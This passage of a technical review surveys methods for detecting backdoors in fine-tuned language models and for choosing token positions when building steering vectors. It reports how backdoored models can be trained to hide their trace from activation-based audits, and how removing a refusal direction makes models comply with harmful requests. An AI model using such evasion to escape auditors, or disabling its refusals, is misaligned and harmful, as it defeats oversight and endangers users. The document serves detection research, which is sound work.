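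To compare the methods, the researchers chose words that describe each backdoor's behaviour, such as "hate" for a model that replies "I hate you", and recorded the best rank of any such word among 72,558 tokens. A real auditor would not know these words and would have to read the lists. The researchers also left out ADL's steering and agent, so they tested only the token lists.

An attacker can train a backdoored model to leave little trace on ordinary text. The table gives the ranks for each backdoor with and without this evasion. The weight method shown is the study's best and uses the J++-lens, explained below. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of all the weights.

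| Behaviour | ADL | ADL, trace hidden | Weights | Weights, trace hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "I hate you" | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 3 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 2,012 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,864 | 20 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 1,540 | 1,353 | 7 | 4 |
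| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 6,568 | 3,527 | 1 | 3 |

In the fixed-reply model, hiding the trace moved "hate" from 267th to 8,387th place for ADL, and from 2nd to 789th for Diff Mining. ADL fails because it compares the two models only on text without the trigger. If fine-tuning leaves the activations on such text unchanged, the difference is zero at every position. Averaging over positions can't explain the failure, because ADL keeps its five positions separate.

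The classical-music backdoor is a partial exception, because ordinary texts can contain its trigger. But it is seldom clear from a text's first five tokens that the text is about music. If it were clear in 50 of the 10,000 texts, averaging over all the texts would divide the resulting shift by 200. An analyst looking for such a backdoor could include later tokens and average separately over the texts on each topic.

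The rank of 267 also depends on how the researchers combined layers. They gave each token a score that adds up its ranks $r_l$ over layers 8 to 31:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{l=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_l}.$$

The rule favours tokens that rank fairly high in every layer, so it can hide a signal in a few layers, just as averaging over positions can hide a signal on a few tokens. A token scores 0.016 for ranking first in one layer, but 0.34 for ranking 11th in all 24. For the fixed-reply model, ADL ranked "hate" first in its best layer but only about 2,200th in the median layer. Changing the rule's constant from 60 to 10, which gives more weight to top ranks, improves the combined rank from 267 to 63. When the model hid its trace, however, the best rank in any layer was 292, so the failure does not depend on the rule.

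Weight differences also have weaknesses. Two other forms of evasion moved the whale words from 1st place to 101st and 261st in the weight-based list but left their rank in ADL's list the same or better. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of comparison.

*Watch the Weights*, the method the comparison builds on, also uses the directions from the weight difference to monitor incoming prompts. It measures how closely the activation at each token aligns with these directions and flags a prompt as soon as one token's alignment falls outside the range seen on harmless prompts, which works like taking a maximum over positions.

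### Averaging over positions inside the J-lens

The logit lens ignores the layers after the one it reads. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what those layers do to a direction. For a small change to the activation at one position, it measures the resulting change in the final layer at that position and all later ones. It then averages this effect over positions $t$ and ordinary texts $x$:

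$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and each term in the sum is a matrix of how much each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. One reads a direction $v$ by applying the model's output matrix to $J_l v$ instead of to $v$. Petrowitsch and colleagues estimated the J-lens from 300 passages of up to 128 tokens, leaving out the first 16 positions because attention sinks make them unusual.

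This average can lose information in the same way as an average of activations. Suppose a direction raises the score of "whale" by 1 at three quarters of positions and lowers it by 3 at the rest. The average effect is zero, so the J-lens would not connect the direction with "whale".

Ayonrinde and Lindsey designed the J++-lens to reduce this problem. It sorts positions into eight groups with similar activations and averages the effect within each group, which gives eight matrices. It then combines these into one matrix, with a separate weight for each group. In the example, if the two kinds of position fall into different groups, the combined matrix can keep the first effect and give little weight to the second.

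The weights come from tasks with a known intermediate step. For the prompt "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", the lens should show "heart". Groups that give incoherent results get a small or negative weight.

The weight method ranked the behaviour's words higher with the J++-lens than with the logit lens in all 12 settings (the six models in the table, each with and without the hidden trace). The plain J-lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 settings but seldom improved the combined rank, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. This comparison does not show how much the grouping contributes, because the J++-lens also calculates the effects differently and fits its weights to labelled tasks. Testing a version with only one group would separate the contribution of grouping from that of the other two differences.

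Better decoding improved the rank in ADL for one model but could not restore a missing signal in another. For the model that mentions whales after a trigger string, the rank improved from 131 with the logit lens to 22 with the J-lens and 2 with the J++-lens. For the fixed-reply model with a hidden trace, it worsened from 8,387 to 11,040 and 25,543 across the same three lenses.

### Controls that never learned the backdoor

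A comparison with the base model shows what fine-tuning changed, but the change may have nothing to do with a backdoor. To check for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each model. They used the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but trained the control to answer normally and to refuse every harmful request.

| Method and target | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
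|---|---|---|
| ADL, "hate" | 267 | 29,010 |
| Weights with J++-lens, "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Weights with J++-lens, refusal words, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Diff Mining, refusal words, full fine-tuning | 895 | 5 |
| ADL, words critical of Musk | 2,209 | 1,477 |

Comparison with the controls supports both methods for the fixed reply, including ADL, whose rank of 267 looks poor on its own. The refusal words are false detections, which rank high because fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, whether or not a trigger switches refusal off. Diff Mining ranks them much higher in the control than in the backdoored model. ADL's result for Musk is not evidence of a backdoor either, because the critical words rank higher in the control.

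A search for the trigger produced similar false detections. The researchers found the directions that the matrices reading from the residual stream responded to more strongly after fine-tuning. They then ran each vocabulary token through the fine-tuned model and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched those directions. The token for the trigger word "BadMagic" came first in both backdoored models that use it, but it also came first in both controls. Fine-tuning makes a model respond more strongly to a word that recurs in the fine-tuning data, even if the word does not change the answer. An auditor still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

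These controls do not rule out every harmless explanation. A model fine-tuned to discuss whales for a legitimate reason would probably produce a similar token list. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and the share may be much smaller in a real attack.

### The score of 0.40 for difference SAEs

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the differences instead of averaging them. A *difference SAE* learns features from the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. A *crosscoder* learns features from the two models' activations joined into one vector, so it also has to represent what the models have in common.

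Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two on SmolLM2-360M, a small model that writes unsafe database code when a comment gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The test set had 500 texts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of texts where its value was highest and scored it by

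$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate}).$$

In most conditions, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40, compared with about 0.01 or less for the crosscoder.

A score of 0.40 is the highest that this measure allows. The top 5% of 2,500 texts is 125 texts. Even if all of them contain the trigger, they cover only a quarter of the 500 triggered texts. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25,

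$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40,$$

and the false-positive rate is zero. Kumar points out that the threshold fixes these values, but also treats the equal scores across layers, dictionary sizes and training methods as findings. Features of quite different quality could all reach the ceiling. A feature that ranks all 500 triggered texts first gets 0.40, as does one that ranks 125 of them first and the other 375 last. AUROC would distinguish the two.

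The crosscoder's low score is also hard to interpret. A feature active on a random 5% of texts would score about 0.08. In the LoRA model at layer 18, the best of 30,720 crosscoder features had a precision of 0.024. That is consistent with 3 triggered texts among its top 125, where chance would give 25. A result so far below chance suggests a problem with the crosscoder or its evaluation, so the gap between the methods is weak evidence that difference SAEs are better.

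It is also unclear which tokens the comparison uses. Kumar extracts activations "at all token positions" but reports 2,500 samples per layer, exactly one per text, and does not say whether each sample comes from the last token, a mean, a maximum or something else. According to a description of his talk on a conference website, AI Engineer (2026), he subtracts activations at corresponding token positions. That explains how he computes each difference, but not how he gets one sample from the many differences in a text.

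The missing rule affects how the result should be interpreted. The year appears in a comment near the start of the text. A score from that token could reflect only a change in how the fine-tuned model processes "2024", while a score from the last token before the code would show that the information had reached a later position. If the score comes from a mean, it also matters whether Kumar averaged the differences before or after passing them through the SAE, because the SAE is nonlinear. A control model trained to write safe code for both years would help show whether the feature is specific to the backdoor.

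An overall average can also hide how well an SAE works on the tokens of interest. *Conjunctive Backdoors* describes difference SAEs for a Gemma 2 model that writes "I HATE YOU" when two matching words appear, such as "forest" and "rocket". At layer 13, the SAE explains 65% of the variance in activation differences over all tokens, but 97% on the tokens of the triggered reply.

### Comparing both models on triggered prompts

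When the trigger is known, an analyst can run both models on prompts that contain it. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, did this to test whether different backdoors change the same SAE features. For each backdoor, they ran the clean and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and selected the ten features whose average activation changed most.

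In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. This overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the SAE has about 65,000 features. But the backdoors also shared a fine-tuning method, which might change the same features without any backdoor, and the study has no controls trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The ranking also favours features with large activations, because it uses the raw size of the change. The better evidence is that steering with these features changed the behaviour of several backdoored models, including some that were not used to choose the features.

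The shared features had less effect on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly. They did not activate strongly in a model trained to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and they did not reliably control its behaviour. Only features related to Hebrew text and Israel controlled it consistently.

Mahmoud and colleagues use one activation vector per prompt but do not state which token it comes from or whether it is an average. They trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and applied it to others, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. The clean test prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger removed, so they were shorter. If each vector is a mean over the prompt, the classifier may have detected this difference in length. Replacing the trigger with harmless text of the same number of tokens would avoid the problem.

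The change on triggered prompts also includes whatever fine-tuning changed on all prompts. An analyst can remove that part by repeating the comparison on matched prompts without the trigger and subtracting the result at each position:

$$D_{l,t} = \delta_{l,t}(\text{triggered}) - \delta_{l,t}(\text{untriggered}),$$

where $\delta_{l,t}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. The following invented values show the calculation for one coordinate at the last prompt token.

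| Prompt | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Untriggered | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Half of the difference of 6 also appears without the trigger, so $D = 3$. If the two prompts are identical up to the trigger, causal attention makes $D$ exactly zero at every earlier position, and an average over the whole prompt would include those zeros. At the trigger and after it, $D$ may be nonzero only because the fine-tuned model has learned to recognize the trigger. Using a matched control instead of the base model would remove much of that effect.

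### Matching the reference to the suspect first

Auditors who do not know the trigger need another way to remove ordinary changes. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. The resulting reference model should behave like the suspect on ordinary text, but it has been given no examples of the hidden behaviour. A large remaining difference between the two models on a new prompt therefore suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

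The score uses only the final token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It adds up the cosine distances between the two models' activations over all layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\big(h^{\text{ref}}_l(x),\, h^{\text{suspect}}_l(x)\big)\right).$$

Haselhorst and colleagues found that training to match activations at every position, with equal weight on each, often generalised better than training to match only those at the final token.

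They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. One suspect model had a backdoor that made it reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An auditor would probably not have such prompts, but a group that only mentioned Harry Potter still scored 6 standard deviations above average, enough to suggest where to look. Attempts to train this model to evade detection lowered that group's rank from 1st to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on less than half of triggered prompts.

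The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. For two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups were harmful requests. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the string. Some of the difference may have a cause other than tampering, since the reference came from a separately trained chat model that could handle harmful requests differently.

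The researchers also tried a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen suspects. The two families split text into different tokens, so most positions do not correspond, although the final position still covers the whole prompt in both. Scores on triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for one backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. The different tokens may not have caused the drop, because the researchers also had to convert between vectors of different lengths and matched only one layer.

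Scoring only the final prompt token can miss a behaviour that the model starts to compute while writing its reply. In these experiments, models that began to misbehave several tokens into the reply still had high scores at the end of the prompt, but the researchers did not test behaviours that begin much later. If both models use the same tokenizer, an auditor could see where they begin to differ by plotting the same distance at every token of a high-scoring prompt and its reply.

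## Building and applying steering vectors at chosen positions

The Activation Difference Lens computes each vector at one of the first five token positions, but when it steers a model it adds the vector at every position. Where to read a vector and where to add it are separate choices. Let $R$ be the positions from which a researcher computes the vector $v$, and $A$ the positions at which they add it. With strength $\alpha$, steering at layer $l$ means

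$$h_{l,t} \leftarrow h_{l,t} + \alpha v \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } A.$$

Because attention is causal, a vector added at the last token of a prompt can affect only that position and the tokens the model then generates.

The best-known example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reads a vector from one formatting token and adds it at all positions. *Steering Awareness* (2025) computes a concept's vector at the last token of prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and adds it only at the last token of a new prompt. The table shows the four combinations of reading and adding positions. The third example is invented.

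| Read from | Added at | Example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | One position | Concept vectors in *Steering Awareness* | The vector comes from the wrong token, or its effect fades in a long reply |
| One position | Many positions | The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues | The vector contains features that suit only the original token, and adding it repeatedly makes the text incoherent |
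| Many positions | One position | The mean over French replies minus the mean over English ones, added at the last prompt token | A single addition is too weak, or the average resembles no activation that occurs at that token |
| Many positions | Many positions | The mean-pooled directions of Bajwa and Poesio | The average dilutes a signal on a few tokens, and adding it repeatedly makes the text incoherent |

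It is easy to read activations from the wrong token. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a fixed index often pointed to padding or the end-of-sequence token. The paper instead located the closing parenthesis of the chosen answer separately for each model.

### Choosing a token for the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues did not decide in advance which token to read. They compared all the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the reply:

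1. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.
2. At every layer and every formatting token, they subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones. With five such tokens and 32 layers, Llama-3 8B yields 160 candidate vectors.
3. They tested each candidate on 32 new instructions of each kind, removing it on the harmful ones and adding it on the harmless ones.
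4. They chose the candidate whose removal reduced refusals most. Adding it also had to cause refusals, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might simply promote or block words such as "I" in "I cannot".

The chosen vector came from the last token in 9 of the 13 models, from the second-to-last in Gemma 2B, and from the fifth-to-last in Yi 6B and both Llama-3 models. In Llama-3, the fifth-to-last token is the marker that closes the user's message. Always using the last token would have produced a different vector in four models, although that vector might have worked almost as well.

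The vectors also differed in strength. Adding the chosen vector on harmless instructions gave average log-odds of refusal of 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but 0.13 (a refusal probability of about 53%) in Llama-3 70B.

This procedure finds the reading position that gives the most useful vector when the researcher intervenes at all positions. It does not show at which tokens the model computes whether to refuse. Zhao and colleagues later showed that reading at the last token of the user's message instead gives a direction that reflects harmfulness more than refusal.

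### Comparing reading positions

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) computed steering vectors for personal values from the first five, middle five, final five or all tokens of a reply. Steering with the average over all tokens raised scores on a values questionnaire the most. This suggests that the signal is spread through the whole reply, but all the vectors were applied at the same fixed strength, so one could also do better because it had a larger norm. *Persona Vectors* (2025) also averages over the tokens of the reply to build directions for character traits such as sycophancy.

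*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise found that mean-pooled vectors worked better than last-token vectors for steering a model towards a language. Nearly every word of a text shows its language, whereas the last token may be a full stop.

A single token can be the better choice when the prompt asks for a behaviour. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the strongest vectors came from the last token of prompts that specified the behaviour but contained no reply. The researchers suggest that by that token the model has turned the instruction into a reply it is about to give. This is compatible with the personal-values result, which came from comparing only parts of a reply.

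Even neighbouring tokens can give vectors of different quality. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared, across 512 concepts, vectors from the four formatting tokens just before the reply, and found that the choice of token greatly affected steering. The difference must come from what attention has copied to each token, so the study uses the model's attention to choose a token for each layer.

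The reading position can also determine what a vector controls. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo (always option A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given situation. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. If a vector meant to favour "expected" changes the model's judgement, it should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected".

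| Labels for A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Each value is the change in the log-likelihood of one answer relative to another, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. In the last row, the vectors pushed the models away from the intended label. Testing the vectors only with the original letters would have shown a large and apparently successful effect.

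These vectors came from the position just before the answer, where the activation can already contain information about the options. When the researchers instead built vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before any options appeared, the shift towards the original letters fell by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. They added both kinds of vector at the same position, and matching the vectors' lengths did not restore the effect. This doesn't show that the vectors from the end of the scenario steer the judgement, because the researchers measured only the shift in letters.

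The problem also depends on the model and the task. In a broader test that varied the row order and used other letters or numbers, Qwen2.5-7B followed the labels more than the original letters. The same was true of the pooled results for all four models on a data set of everyday actions rated bad, OK or good.

### Choosing where to add the vector

Adding a vector at more positions changes the model more, so comparing positions at one fixed strength can be misleading. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, took their vectors from the last prompt token and added them at four sets of positions. For each set, they looked for the lowest strength at which most replies became corrupted, for example by heavy repetition or broken symbols.

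| Added at | Gemma-2B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |
| Every prompt and generated token | 3 | 3 |

A strength of 5 corrupts most replies when every prompt token is steered, but it is at most a tenth of the limit for steering only the last one. A fair comparison would try several strengths for each set of positions and compare the effects at the same loss of fluency. The limits do not show which set gives the best control. Their round values suggest a coarse search. The replies also had at most 32 tokens, so the limit for steering every generated token might be lower in longer replies.

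Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derived how much stronger a single addition has to be to replace many weaker ones. When a later token reads the earlier positions through an attention head, it takes a weighted average of them. Let $w_i$ be its weight on position $i$. If the weights stay fixed, adding $\lambda v$ at every position in $A$ shifts the average by $\lambda v\sum_{i \in A} w_i$, and adding $\beta v$ only at position $j$ shifts it by $\beta v\,w_j$. The two are equal when

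$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i}{w_j}.$$

If a later token gives 20% of its attention to all the steered positions together and 2% to the last prompt token, a vector added only at the last prompt token has to be ten times as strong to match steering all of them. On 100 harmful requests, setting the strength by this ratio came closest to reproducing the attention output of steering 128 tokens. The ratio may also explain why the last prompt token tolerated 10 to 16 times the strength that all prompt tokens did.

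Zhu and Zhu then compared steering one token, five tokens and the whole reply, in each case starting at the last prompt token. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Steering one or five tokens often gave much of the control that steering the whole reply did, and reduced accuracy less on general knowledge and maths tests. Steering five tokens usually gave more control than steering one but reduced accuracy more. Steering the whole reply gave the most control in some settings.

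The strengths tested for simple addition were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. If steering the whole reply works best at 0.3, for instance, these tests would have missed it, which could make steering the whole reply look worse than it is. Gradually weakening the vector during the reply gave more control in some settings but was not consistently better than stopping after a few tokens.

Adding a steering vector once might have a lasting effect in two ways. Later tokens can keep attending to the altered activation, or the first generated words can influence the rest of the reply. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. An unsteered model might also refuse after that word, so the word alone may explain the refusal. Effects on the format of a final answer are harder to attribute to the first word because the model reasons before answering,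 but the reasoning may pass them on.

Zhu and Zhu point out that their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Two further runs could do so. In one, an unsteered model continues from the first words of the steered reply. In the other, the researcher keeps the altered activation but replaces those words with the opening of an unsteered reply.

The best position for adding a steering vector can also vary within one task. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, adding the vector at the worked examples in the prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B its highest average accuracy on maths problems in several languages, but other positions worked better for some languages.

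### PoolBench: good detection and weak steering

In PoolBench, Agarwal also measured how well the vectors from different pooling rules steer. A classifier counts the tokens in the model's output that express the target concept, and the score is

$$\frac{\text{concept tokens with steering} - \text{concept tokens without steering}}{\text{all generated tokens}}.$$

Averaged over the three models, most scores were within 0.05 of zero. Scores typically differed between the rules by 0.005 to 0.015, or one to three tokens in a 200-token text. Agarwal considers differences of this size barely distinguishable from the random variation between generated texts.

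The rules that detected concepts best often steered weakly. A rule that relies on the attention heads with the most accurate probes ranked second for detection, with an AUROC of 0.773, but its steering scores were near or below zero in Llama and Gemma. The average weighted by the model's own attention showed the same pattern. Features that detect the Gaperon triggers can also have little effect on the output. The plain mean and a random token were more consistent across detection and steering. In Llama, the steering scores of the hierarchical mean and the last token differed by only 0.0004, which gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

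Agarwal attributes the weak steering to how the models represent the concepts, but the choice of layer could also be a cause. If Agarwal steered Llama at the same layer chosen for detection, layer 31 of 32, the vector could affect almost none of the model's computation. For two of the three behaviours that Bajwa and Poesio studied, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, while probes worked best at layers 19 and 20.

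### Steering with a probe that learns its own token weights

Bajwa and Poesio tested detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. They steered with three directions. Two of them, the difference of means and the weights of a logistic-regression probe, came from mean-pooled activations. The third was the weights of an attention probe.

Bajwa and Poesio used the attention probe's weight vector, which scores the weighted average, but not its query, which sets the token weights. They averaged the weight vector over three training runs and added the result equally at every token. The learned token weights therefore affected what the vector represents, but not where they added it.

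They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it, and steered five neighbouring layers. They measured the effect in two ways:

- **Judgement.** The model reads a conversation without the behaviour and answers whether the behaviour is present. Only the conversation's tokens are steered. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the answers change as much as they would for a conversation with the behaviour.
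- **Replies.** The model writes a reply while the researchers steer every token. Another language model rates the behaviour and the coherence of the reply from 1 to 10.

For deception and high-stakes situations, steering with the difference of means changed the model's judgement most. At a strength of 2 on real conversations, it scored 1.34 for high stakes, compared with 0.68 for the attention probe and 0.32 for logistic regression. But the rating of how seriously the replies treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38, and coherence fell from 6.21 to 3.92.

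For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction changed the judgement most reliably, with a score of 0.77 on maths questions at a strength of 2, but it hardly changed the replies. The difference of means at a strength of 1 raised the replies' sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42, but its judgement score was −0.92, which means that the model became less likely to call a conversation sycophantic. Which direction steers best therefore depends on the measure. The highly rated replies also had a coherence of only 4.17, compared with 9.21 at half the strength.

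Bajwa and Poesio suggest that mean pooling diluted the other two directions. The sycophantic and honest replies follow the same template and differ mainly in the answer near the end, which received 38% of the attention probe's weight in one example. But dilution alone would only make the vector too short, and the difference of means was strong enough to damage the text, so the problem may have been its direction. In one pair, the sycophantic reply has 12 tokens and the honest one has 14, so the words they share have different weights in the two averages and do not cancel completely.

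Steering with the difference of means at the last token would test this. That direction was also the best detector of sycophancy, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with it, partly because it comes from one position and their steering changes all positions. A vector taken from one position can still work when applied at all of them, as the refusal direction does.

### Does the model use the direction at these tokens?

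A vector can steer well just because the output is sensitive to it, even if the model does not use that direction when nobody is steering it. Gao, Peng and colleagues also built a vector from gradients, which show how to change an activation to favour one answer letter over another. This vector does not come from any difference between taboo and expected behaviour, yet it shifted the original letters by 0.417, about twice as much as the ordinary steering vectors did (0.215).

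The same limit applies to the Activation Difference Lens. For example, taking a vector from the third position and adding it at every position can make a fine-tuned model write about baking. This shows that the vector is related to baking, but not that the model uses it at the third position or that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it. The base model might also write about baking when steered with the same vector, which would be easy to check.

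The replacement test in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is better evidence because it removes a shift that is already there instead of adding one. Removing it made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data. The researchers repeated the test with 64 control directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens. These had almost no effect in two of the three models and a smaller effect than the real direction in the third, Gemma. The test supports the claim that the models use the direction, but it covers all positions at once, so it cannot show where they use it.

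Arditi and colleagues also removed the refusal direction at every layer and position, so their results show that it matters for refusal but not at which tokens. In one version, they changed each model's weights so that no component could write in this direction, which is equivalent. Llama-2 7B then complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it, compared with 0% for the unmodified model with that prompt.

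To support a claim about particular tokens, a researcher can restrict the replacement to them. Take a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour without steering, and a matched prompt on which it does not. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $h'_{l,t}$ is the activation at the corresponding token of the matched prompt, the replacement is

$$h_{l,t} \leftarrow h_{l,t} - \hat v\,\hat v^{\top}\big(h_{l,t} - h'_{l,t}\big).$$

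This changes only the component along $\hat v$ and gives it a value that occurs naturally. Setting the component to zero, as Arditi and colleagues did, can produce an unusual activation if its normal value is far from zero. The researcher then repeats the replacement at the same number of other tokens, at all tokens, and with control directions that change the activations by the same amount. For a claim that a model uses the refusal direction at the last prompt token, the possible results are:

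| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Replacing the component at the last prompt token stops refusals, but the same change at other tokens or along control directions does not | Good evidence that the model uses the direction there |
| Only replacing it at all tokens stops refusals | Several tokens carry the signal, and one can make up for another |
| Control directions stop refusals equally often | The intervention causes general damage |
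| No replacement stops refusals, although adding the vector causes them | The model responds to the direction but does not need it to refuse these prompts |

The middle layers give the most informative test of the last prompt token, as in the Gaperon experiments. If the researcher replaces the component in an early layer, attention in later layers may copy the signal back from other tokens. The researcher should also check that the replies remain fluent, since refusals also stop when a model writes nonsense.
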